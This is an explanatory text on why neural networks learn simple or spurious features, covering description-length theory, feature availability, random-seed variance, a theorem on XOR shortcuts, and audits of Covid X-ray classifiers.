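Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N photographs to a colleague who already has the photographs. She can first send a model that predicts the labels, and then send whatever extra information the colleague needs to recover the actual ones. If the model gives the correct label a probability q, that label costs −log₂ q bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a coin flip costs one bit. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the expected length of the message is

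L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with using the true probabilities. The theory holds that a trained network behaves like the model for which this total is smallest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose cow photographs come from a set of fixed cameras, and most of the cows stand on grass. A grass model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.12 bits per label. A shape model takes 600 bits and wastes 0.02 bits per label, because some of the animals are half hidden. A third model recognises each camera from the scenery and has learned what usually appears in front of it, which helps when the animal is hard to see. It takes 2,600 bits and wastes none, but it may fail at a new site.

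| Training photographs (N) | Grass model | Shape model | Camera model | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 220 | 620 | 2,600 | Grass |
| 5,000 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | Grass and shape tie |
| 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,600 | Shape |
| 100,000 | 12,100 | 2,600 | 2,600 | Shape and camera tie |
| 200,000 | 24,100 | 4,600 | 2,600 | Camera |

In general, a more complex model 2 overtakes a simpler model 1 at

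N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

For grass and shape this is 500/0.10 = 5,000, and for shape and camera it is 2,000/0.02 = 100,000. More data therefore helps at first but later hurts, at least for a developer who wants to use the model at new sites. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes protect a model, because with less data, complicated but unreliable cues are not worth their added complexity.

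In the original cow problem, by contrast, grass and shape both predict every label, so neither model wastes any bits. D₁ − D₂ is therefore zero, no switch point exists, and only L₁ and L₂ matter to the comparison. The theory predicts the simpler model at every N, so more photographs of the same kind would not change the result. It makes this prediction even if the two models differ by only one bit, whereas the prior over functions described earlier would give the simpler model odds of two to one.

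The two models have to be exactly equally accurate, however. Suppose one photograph in a thousand breaks the link between cows and grass. The grass model then needs about 0.0114 extra bits per label. If the shape model takes 500 more bits to describe but needs no extra bits for the labels, its total description becomes the shorter one at about 44,000 photographs, of which only about 44 break the link. In practice, a few dozen photographs of cows on beaches could therefore matter a great deal.

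Features that are equally accurate but imperfect also complicate prediction. If two features are each right 90% of the time but make different mistakes, a model that uses both can be more accurate than a model that uses either one alone. The theory currently compares models that use separate sets of features, which Marty and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Testing the switch points

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each digit was also red or green, and some images had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels down the right edge.

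In one experiment, the shape of the digit always gave the right label, while the colour was right 75% of the time. In another, the shape was right only 85% of the time, and colour was useless by itself because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A watermark showed which meaning applied, so a network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could combine them with the colour and get every label right.

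To predict the switch points, the researchers estimated L(p) for each feature. They shuffled all the other features so that only that one carried information, then trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples. They added up the extra bits these networks needed to encode new labels, compared with a fully trained network. L(p) is low for a feature that networks can learn from a few examples and high for one that takes thousands. For D(p), they measured how well each single-feature model predicted labels in the original task.

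The networks switched features as predicted. In the first experiment, they relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. In the second, they relied on shape with an intermediate amount of data and on the watermark with a large amount. The team then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across these variations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. They were also close to equal, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, because it could occur even if every prediction were off by the same factor.

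The theory was less accurate about how the switch happens. It predicts a sudden jump, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. The tests also used only small fully connected networks, because the theory's estimates require training a new network for every sample size. A switch point exists only when one feature is more accurate than the other, so these comparisons don't test the prediction for equally accurate features. Shah and colleagues' slab experiments do, and the networks in them relied on the simplest feature.

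### Availability and predictivity

Description length doesn't obviously account for a feature's size in the image, which seems likely to matter too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a feature's predictivity, or how often it points to the right label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

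The researchers set in advance how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example started as two numbers, one for each feature, and a fixed procedure turned these into an input of 100 numbers. Multiplying a feature's contribution by a larger factor made the feature more available. Passing it through layers of a random network made it less available, because a learner would have to undo those layers. Some reliance on a less predictive feature can be sensible, so the researchers compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier and counted only the reliance beyond that classifier's as bias.

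When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced it.

The result for linear models is compatible with the two-feature cow model, where the scale of the grass measurement decided which feature dominated. Shape and grass never disagreed in those training photographs, so the data did not determine which one to use. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features often disagreed, so one set of weights was best. A linear model can reach it at any scale by giving smaller weights to larger inputs.

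In very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, an approximate rule describes the trade-off between a feature's scale and how well it predicts the class. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation involves several approximations, so one should not expect that figure to hold in a real network, but the calculation needs no information from a trained one.

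Availability also seems to matter in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour gave evidence about the label. The network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if it predicted the label less reliably.

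They then used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matched the bird. As this match became more reliable, the networks depended on the background much more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. To guess whether a cow detector would rely on grass, one could therefore start by measuring how much of each photograph is grass.

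### Feature strength in language models

Language models are usually pre-trained on a huge amount of text before they are fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. A feature that is hard for a network to learn from scratch may therefore be easy for a pre-trained model to use. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training reduces the description length of complex solutions, so that a model can switch to them with less data.

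Lovering and colleagues found that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easy it is to extract after pre-training, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this work and finds a similar bias in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers.

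Other researchers have tested features against each other in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For one pair, they fine-tuned the model to tell Spanish passages containing code from English passages without code. They then tested it on English passages with code and Spanish passages without it, and it sorted them by language. They did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores matches how strongly the model relies on one feature over the other.

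When the researchers calculated the scores without one pair of features and then used them to predict which of the two would win, the prediction was right 92.4% of the time. Language and a spelling style that replaces letters with digits were among the strongest features, while whether a passage was truthful was among the weakest. An AI system carried out most of the experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

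Strength in this sense may have little to do with simplicity. It isn't obvious that "written in Spanish" has a shorter description than "contains code", and the ranking doesn't depend on whether it does. The ranking shows that the outcome of one contest helps predict the outcomes of others, which it wouldn't if each choice were an accident of that particular run.

### Is simplicity measured before training?

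If "simple" only means "whatever the network used", the claim that networks use simple features is true by definition and predicts nothing. Whether this objection holds depends on the experiment.

The predictions for the artificial datasets were testable. Shah and colleagues fixed the number of linear pieces before training, and Hermann and colleagues fixed the scale, so the results could have proved them wrong. Those measures are harder to apply elsewhere. *Sometimes less is more* observes that counting linear pieces is hard outside toy datasets, though it expects the competing measures of simplicity to be highly correlated in practice.

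One measurement that works on ordinary images is how easily a feature can be decoded from the untrained network. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict the label equally well, training favours the one that is easiest to decode in this way, and sometimes favours it even over a feature that predicts the label better. The measurement takes little compute and can be made before training, so it could be used to forecast which feature a network will rely on. But it ranks features by how well they suit a particular network, and the ranking might differ for another architecture.

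For the compression theory, Marty and colleagues measured how quickly networks learn each feature alone and used that to predict what happens when the features compete, rather than calling whichever feature won simple. The prediction could have failed, since a network might learn two features quickly in isolation but combine them unexpectedly. However, their L(p) comes from training the same kind of network, so it depends on the network as well as the rule being learned. The results therefore show that networks tend to rely on what they learn quickly, but not that this ranking would agree with a measure of simplicity that ignores the network.

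The method also has a practical problem. To estimate how hard the shape rule is to learn, a developer needs photographs in which shape predicts the label and grass does not. If she has enough of those, she can train on them and avoid the cow problem. She also has to know which features are competing, and the ones she hasn't thought of are likely to cause the most trouble.

The objection is stronger against some of the work on real images. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define availability using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. A labelling of the images is highly available if learning one example's label mostly helps with the others. In bird photographs and celebrity portraits, labels based on shortcuts were more available than the correct labels.

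However, the researchers identified those shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on the test set. The result may help explain why the network used them, but it was not a prediction made in advance. Lim and colleagues' digit experiment is better in this respect because they added the shortcut themselves, as a patch in the corner of the image, and so knew what it was from the start. The shortcut's availability rose with the size of the patch.

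Any forecast also has to account for the starting weights. Shah and colleagues trained networks to classify by slab features, then continued training on data that also had a linear feature. These networks came to rely on both, whereas networks with random starting weights used only the linear feature. So a feature's complexity alone doesn't determine whether a network will rely on it, even in an artificial dataset where everyone agrees on how to measure complexity.

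### A result that is hard to fit

According to the compression theory, a network can use a less accurate feature only while data are scarce. After training on 40,000 examples, Shah and colleagues' networks used a feature that was 95% accurate instead of one that was 100% accurate. The theory can account for this result only if 40,000 examples count as scarce data.

For 10% of the examples, the linear feature carries no information about the label, so each of those labels takes at least one bit to encode on average. A model that uses only this feature therefore needs at least 0.1 bits per example to encode the labels, or 4,000 bits over the whole training set. A slab model needs none, so the theory's formula predicts that the network will use a slab feature unless the slab model itself takes over 4,000 more bits to describe than the linear one.

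If simplicity is measured with an ordinary code, the switch should take far fewer examples. Both models have to specify where their feature lies in the input, but the slab model needs six cut points instead of one. At 10 bits per cut point, that adds 50 bits, so the theory predicts a switch at about 500 examples, which is badly wrong for the experiment.

Under Marty and colleagues' measure, the theory's prediction might be right. If a network needs 10,000 examples before it does better than guessing on the slab features, it has already accumulated about 10,000 bits. The switch would then come at around 100,000 examples, and the theory would correctly predict that networks use the linear feature at 40,000. Shah and colleagues established that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, but not how many are necessary. It would help to measure how quickly networks learn the slabs alone,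 and to repeat the contest between the features with several hundred thousand examples to see whether the networks switch.

Another possible explanation is that gradient descent only follows the loss downhill and never compares the two descriptions. The networks in this experiment scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training data but only about 95% on new data, so they must have memorised many of the labels that the linear feature couldn't predict. Once a network has memorised those labels, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to push it towards the slabs, even if they would have given a shorter description overall.

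*Sometimes less is more* has evidence for both views. All its features are parity rules, which are harder to learn when they involve more bits. In one set of experiments, an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time competed with another feature whose size and reliability varied. With 80,000 or more training examples, both transformers and fully connected networks learned to use the best feature available, as the compression theory predicts.

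But the number of training steps also mattered. A transformer trained on 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity rule scored 50.1% on new examples after 10,000 steps, no better than guessing. With the same amount of data and 100,000 steps, it scored 100%. L(p) + N·D(p) does not include the number of steps. One could treat the training budget as part of the learner, but then one would have to measure L(p) again for every budget.

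In another test, a complex feature that was always right competed with five easy ones that were each right 60% of the time. The transformers often did worse with an unlimited supply of fresh examples than with 8,000, although the theory implies that more data should favor the complex feature. These failures concern what the network can learn in the time it has, which a theory about the best available description doesn't cover.

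The forecasts are therefore most reliable when one feature is clearly easier to learn and at least as accurate. They are less reliable for predicting how much extra accuracy will make a network switch to a harder feature. If two features are equally accurate and equally simple, none of these measures predicts which one a network will rely on. Shah and colleagues created this situation with a dataset made up entirely of 5-slab features, and networks trained on it relied on different features depending on their random starting weights.

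## How much does the random seed still decide?

With real datasets, researchers can rarely tell in advance whether two solutions are as closely matched as Shah and colleagues' slab features. They can instead train the same model many times, changing only the seed, and check whether the resulting models behave alike.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for altered contrast and 0.3 for altered brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its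 accuracy on the altered ones.

Pre-training on far more images didn't remove the variation. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pre-trained version, varying the seed and how they initialized the new weights. These copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.8 points on pixelated images, smaller than ResNet-50's, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, larger than ResNet-50's.

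The seed clearly matters here, but it might not determine which rule a copy learns, since copies could differ by a few points while relying on much the same features. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and these copies do seem to have learned different rules. All of them began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

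Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which catches models that rely on word overlap. Such a model outputs "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the words are the same. On swaps like this one, the copies scored between 0% and 66%. The average was 19%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

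How much the seed mattered depended on the grammar of the first sentence. When it was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", none of the 100 networks got more than 4% of the examples right. When it contained a phrase such as "behind the manager", the same networks' scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, points from which no small step lowers it, and that training is equally likely to reach any of them. The choice among them would then be essentially arbitrary. But the average score was far below chance, so if the minima are equally likely to be reached, most of them must correspond to models that rely on word overlap, which would itself be a bias.

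*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some evidence from Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did relatively well on word overlap lie in different basins from those that failed. Basins are regions of low loss separated by weights with higher loss. A small difference early in training could therefore have a lasting effect if it sent two copies into different basins.

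### Two grammar rules that fit equally well

With BERT, nobody knows exactly how well each rule would have scored on the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) avoided this problem by building a task on which two rules always agree. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

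One way to turn a statement into a question is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which the researchers call the linear rule. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In every training question, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the same result. They give different results for a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On a test of such statements, a network that follows the linear rule scores 0% and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

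The training data could also include statements that the network only had to repeat. In right-branching statements, any extra clause comes at the end. In centre-embedded ones, the extra clause separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn example. Qin and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds and trained networks from 50 random seeds on each mixture. Every network scored 100% on held-out questions of the ambiguous kind.

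| Statements to repeat | Result on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | About 25%, so neither rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, the linear rule |
| Substantial amounts of both | Stable runs near 0% or 100%, others unstable |
| All centre-embedded | Mostly the hierarchical rule |

None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements, or when it contained only questions and no statements to repeat. Other seeds might succeed, but if more than about 6% did, the chance of seeing no successes in 50 would be below 5%.

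When trained only on right-branching statements, the networks scored about what guessing would, so their uniform failure doesn't mean that they all chose the linear rule. Making just 1% of the statements centre-embedded was enough for them to learn the linear rule consistently.

The statements contain no evidence about how to form questions, so both rules remain equally accurate whatever the mixture. But the networks also learn to predict each next word in the statements. In centre-embedded statements, a clause separates the subject from its verb, so the nearest noun is an unreliable guide to the verb, and representing the sentence's structure helps to predict it. A network that already represents this structure may need little more to apply the hierarchical rule to questions. These statements would then reduce the additional description length that the hierarchical rule requires.

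If gradient descent favours the simpler rule, its choice should be consistent across seeds when one rule fits the data much more simply, and close to a coin toss when the two are similarly simple. The results roughly fit this. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs settled on the same rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs followed one rule and some the other. However, the mixtures with unpredictable outcomes weren't centred on equal proportions. Even 1% of right-branching statements made the hierarchical rule much less likely.

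Many runs on mixed data never settled at all. Their accuracy on the separating questions swung up and down during training, while their in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. To measure this, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where Accₜ is the accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests. A network that keeps to one rule has a TV of about 0, and one that switched completely between every two tests would have a TV of 1. The two peaks at 0% and 100% are clear only after one leaves out the runs with high TV. For those runs, which rule the developer gets depends partly on when she stops training.

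The seed's influence also depends on when training stops. On the original version of the dataset, every run followed the linear rule around the time the training loss levelled off, and some networks later moved towards the hierarchical rule. A developer who stopped when the loss levelled off would therefore have got the same rule from every seed.

More varied data can also make the outcome more consistent. Qin and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 centre-embedded statements and varied only the number of different sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, the networks memorised them and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

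Li and colleagues also trained 79 transformers to form questions, and these fell into two groups, one for each rule. The networks they trained on parentheses included a third group that the researchers hadn't planned for. On unfamiliar strings, networks in this group only checked whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so these networks must have been doing something else on familiar data. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore differ in ways that a comparison between two known rules would miss.

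All these tasks use artificial data, and Qin and colleagues' networks had a vocabulary of just 72 words. A similar split appears in a pre-trained vision model, though across far fewer runs. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects in an image were identical. Most seeds of a vision transformer trained on squiggles scored nearly 100% on other kinds of object, but one of the five scored far lower. Another model, trained on handwritten characters, had two low-scoring seeds out of five.

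The researchers saw no such split in their other combinations of model and training data, but they could have missed some. If one seed in five fails, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### When the shortcut has exceptions

In the grammar task, both rules were consistent with every training question. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied shortcuts that were sometimes wrong. They gave a small transformer lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and it had to output whether each list's sum was odd or even. In one task the shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, and in the other it was to check the first number.

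The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right label in the training data. They tested the networks on 2,048 lists where the shortcut was always wrong. A seed counted as successful if its network got all 2,048 right at any check during training. The table gives the number of successful seeds out of 30.

| Shortcut | Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
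| Largest number | 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest number | 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest number | 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Largest number | 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| First number | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| First number | 1 layer, 2 heads | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| First number | 2 layers, 1 head | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| First number | 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 20 | 23 |

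A shortcut that is right 50% of the time carries no information, so it didn't mislead the networks that failed to learn the true rule in that setting. Two-layer networks learned the true rule more often as the shortcut became more reliable. One-layer networks rarely learned the true rule when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

The result for two-layer networks is hard to explain with the compression theory. With 16,384 training examples, a model that uses only the shortcut needs about 16,400 bits to encode the labels if the shortcut is right half of the time, but only about 7,700 if it is right 90% of the time. A more reliable shortcut therefore leaves less to gain from learning the true rule, yet networks learned the true rule with more of the seeds when the shortcut was more reliable.

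Chou and Hoang's proposed explanation is that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss and produce very small gradients, so the exceptions have more influence. When the shortcut fit 90% of the training examples, the exceptions produced gradients about 17 times as large as the other examples in networks with two layers and two heads. That figure compares equal-sized sets, but the exceptions are outnumbered nine to one in the training data, which reduces their advantage to a factor of about two. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't intervene on the gradients to see whether the outcome changed.

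They repeated the experiment with three labels, given by the remainder when the sum is divided by three. A shortcut that carries no information about the label is then right a third of the time. With the first number as the shortcut, 28 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded when it was right 15% of the time, none at 33%, and 27 at 50%. So success depended on how far the shortcut's accuracy was from chance, in either direction. With the largest number as the shortcut, only 8, 1 and 5 networks of this size succeeded at the same three accuracies. One-layer, one-head networks did better with that shortcut, with 15 successes at 50%, so a second layer doesn't always help.

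The counts are also imprecise, since 23 successes in 30 seeds are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 90%. Networks that reached the true rule also didn't always keep it. In the largest-number task with stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached it at the 90% threshold, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance.

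### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

A developer might train a network with many different seeds and keep the copy with the highest test score, but this helps only if the score reflects a real advantage. Jordan (2023) tested whether it does in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, by training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

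The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. On this task, though, seeds that did well on some test images had almost no advantage on others. Jordan divided the test set into two halves of 5,000 images, and the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The single best run on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

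Nearly all of the variation came from chance errors on individual images. Suppose a share εᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, and that an error on one image makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The variance of the test error across runs is then

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images. For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. The answer was a standard deviation of about 0.033 points.

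The networks were still not identical. About 36% of runs classified one test image correctly, so whether a developer's network recognised that image depended largely on the seed. These differences averaged out over thousands of images.

The differences between seeds averaged out less well when the test images differed from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found that accuracy across their 50 copies of a model varied about as much as random errors would produce on ordinary photographs, but more than that on photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints.

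Fine-tuning can be an exception even when the data doesn't change. Jordan estimated that performance on new examples from the same source had a standard deviation between runs of 2.08 points for the larger of two versions of BERT and 0.21 points for the smaller. Choosing the best of several runs could therefore bring a real improvement for the larger version.

The seed can also still affect properties other than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits and used software to try to prove that no tiny change to an image could alter the network's answer. At one size of change, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

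On the digits, seeds that gave more proofs on one half of the images also tended to give more on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Le and Cao checked only 100 images per network, and they stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, which helps to explain why the accuracies were so close. But the differences on the digits are too large and consistent to be the kind of noise that Jordan found.

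### One peak or two

Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks differed in small ways that largely cancelled out, whereas the stable grammar networks divided into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that more data or a larger model can change how many runs fall into each group. They trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks never added the longer numbers correctly, despite perfect scores on familiar lengths. At many of the larger sizes, some runs did well and others failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success.

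The researchers saw something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs didn't learn to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 learned the format. A model three times as large learned it consistently at 10%. This experiment tests whether a model acquires a skill rather than which of two equally accurate rules it learns. Still, the seed again mattered most for mixtures between those where nearly every run failed and those where every run succeeded.

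Simplicity bias is therefore compatible with variation between seeds. The bias, data, architecture and training settings together set how likely each solution is, and the seed determines which one a particular run finds. Even a strong bias can leave many solutions possible, as in the Boolean experiment, where 1,000 initialisations led to many different functions.

When two rules compete, the distribution of scores across seeds may have two peaks. If a share p of seeds score 100% on a test that separates the rules and the rest score 0%, the average score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and no run scores near the average. Even at p = 0.99, it is about 10 points, roughly 300 times the variation that Jordan estimated for CIFAR-10.

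In the rough estimate used earlier for the cow problem, a rule that is d bits shorter than the other has odds of 2ᵈ to 1 in its favour. If the rule goes from five bits longer to five bits shorter, p rises from 3% to 97%. Real networks needn't follow this formula, and a different optimizer or learning rate may also shift p. But the estimate suggests that a modest change in the data could move p from near 0% or 100% to near 50%, where the choice of rule depends heavily on the seed.

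Networks can vary little across seeds and still learn the wrong rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, Qin and colleagues' networks consistently learned the linear rule, so trying another seed would not have helped a developer who wanted correct English questions.

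## What happens when the simplest feature is the misleading one?

When a simple feature is spurious, a network may make the same mistake with every random seed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in one artificial task and shows how learning the simple feature can hinder learning the right one.

### A shortcut that almost every seed takes

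Each input in the task is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. If only one of the two is known, both labels are equally likely. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

XOR corresponds to cow shape in the cow problem, the third number to grass, and λ to the share of photographs that break the link between shape and grass. The XOR rule is always right. The shortcut is right for the whole majority group but always wrong for the minority group, so it is slightly less accurate.

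The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts from small random weights. SGD trains it on logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight per input number, including the shortcut, and one outgoing weight.

In some units, the shortcut weight and the outgoing weight start with opposite signs, so the unit's response to the shortcut pushes the output away from the label. Training flips the sign of the shortcut weight in those units during a very short opening phase, after which the two signs agree in every unit.

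The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially, much as the weights did in the two-layer cow model. Let w be the size of a unit's shortcut weight, v the size of its weights along the XOR pattern, θ the scale of the starting weights and η the learning rate. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each step changes them by

- shortcut: η(w + θ)
- XOR: at most η(v + θ/√d)

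Both grow in proportion to their current size, at the same rate, but the fixed amount also added at each step is √d times as large for the shortcut, or 100 times as large with 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical example is just the value of the third number.

The last phase takes up most of the training. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how far the output is on the correct side. As in Chou and Hoang's explanation, the examples that fit the shortcut soon contribute very little, while the exceptions still contribute. But the examples that fit the shortcut also contain most of the evidence for XOR, so the XOR weights almost stop growing, and if λ is tiny there are too few exceptions to make up for it.

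The theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases. With a probability that tends to 1 over the starting weights and the training data, the trained network then satisfies

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

where C is a positive constant. As d grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. The in-distribution score also tends to 100%, because the minority makes up a vanishing share of the data.

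A developer who tried another seed would therefore almost never get a different result. In the grammar experiment, all 50 seeds missed the hierarchical rule, but the true success rate could still have been a few per cent. Here, the share of seeds that avoid the shortcut tends to zero.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks with inputs of ±1 and a single shortcut competing with a single core feature. It describes the network after roughly as many steps as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the network may still learn XOR later. The condition on λ is hard to apply to a particular dataset. For a million inputs, 1/log d is about 0.07, but the theorem describes the limit as d grows and doesn't specify how far below that figure λ must be.

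If λ stays constant as d grows, the network may eventually learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated small networks with 100 inputs. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights grew, then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The networks later classified both groups correctly, although some units still responded to the shortcut.

A simplified analysis of a single unit gives an idea of how long this might take. The shortcut weight settles where the pull of the majority balances that of the minority, and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

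R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Growth rate R(λ) | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 1% | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

So a developer who stops training after 1,000 steps might get XOR with 10% exceptions but the shortcut with 1%, regardless of the seed. The growth rate approaches zero as λ does. In the original cow problem, grass never fails, so no exceptions start this process. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for constant λ preliminary, and they have not proved that a full network behaves like the single unit.

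### Covid classifiers that recognised the source of the X-ray

Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers built many neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive cases from one collection of images and all their negative cases from another. Any visible difference between the collections could then predict the label.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited such classifiers in 2021. They trained networks using the methods in the published papers, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where they worked. The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images that stood in for those from new hospitals.

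The team then looked for the features responsible by mapping which regions of each X-ray influenced the answer. The maps often highlighted text markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, either alongside the lungs or instead of them. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers also swapped the written text between positive and negative X-rays, which confirmed that the networks relied on it.

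According to Physics World, the team allowed for randomness in training by auditing hundreds of slightly altered versions of a representative model. Changing the architecture had little effect, while changing the data had a large one. This suggests that the failure came mainly from the data and would have recurred in most runs.

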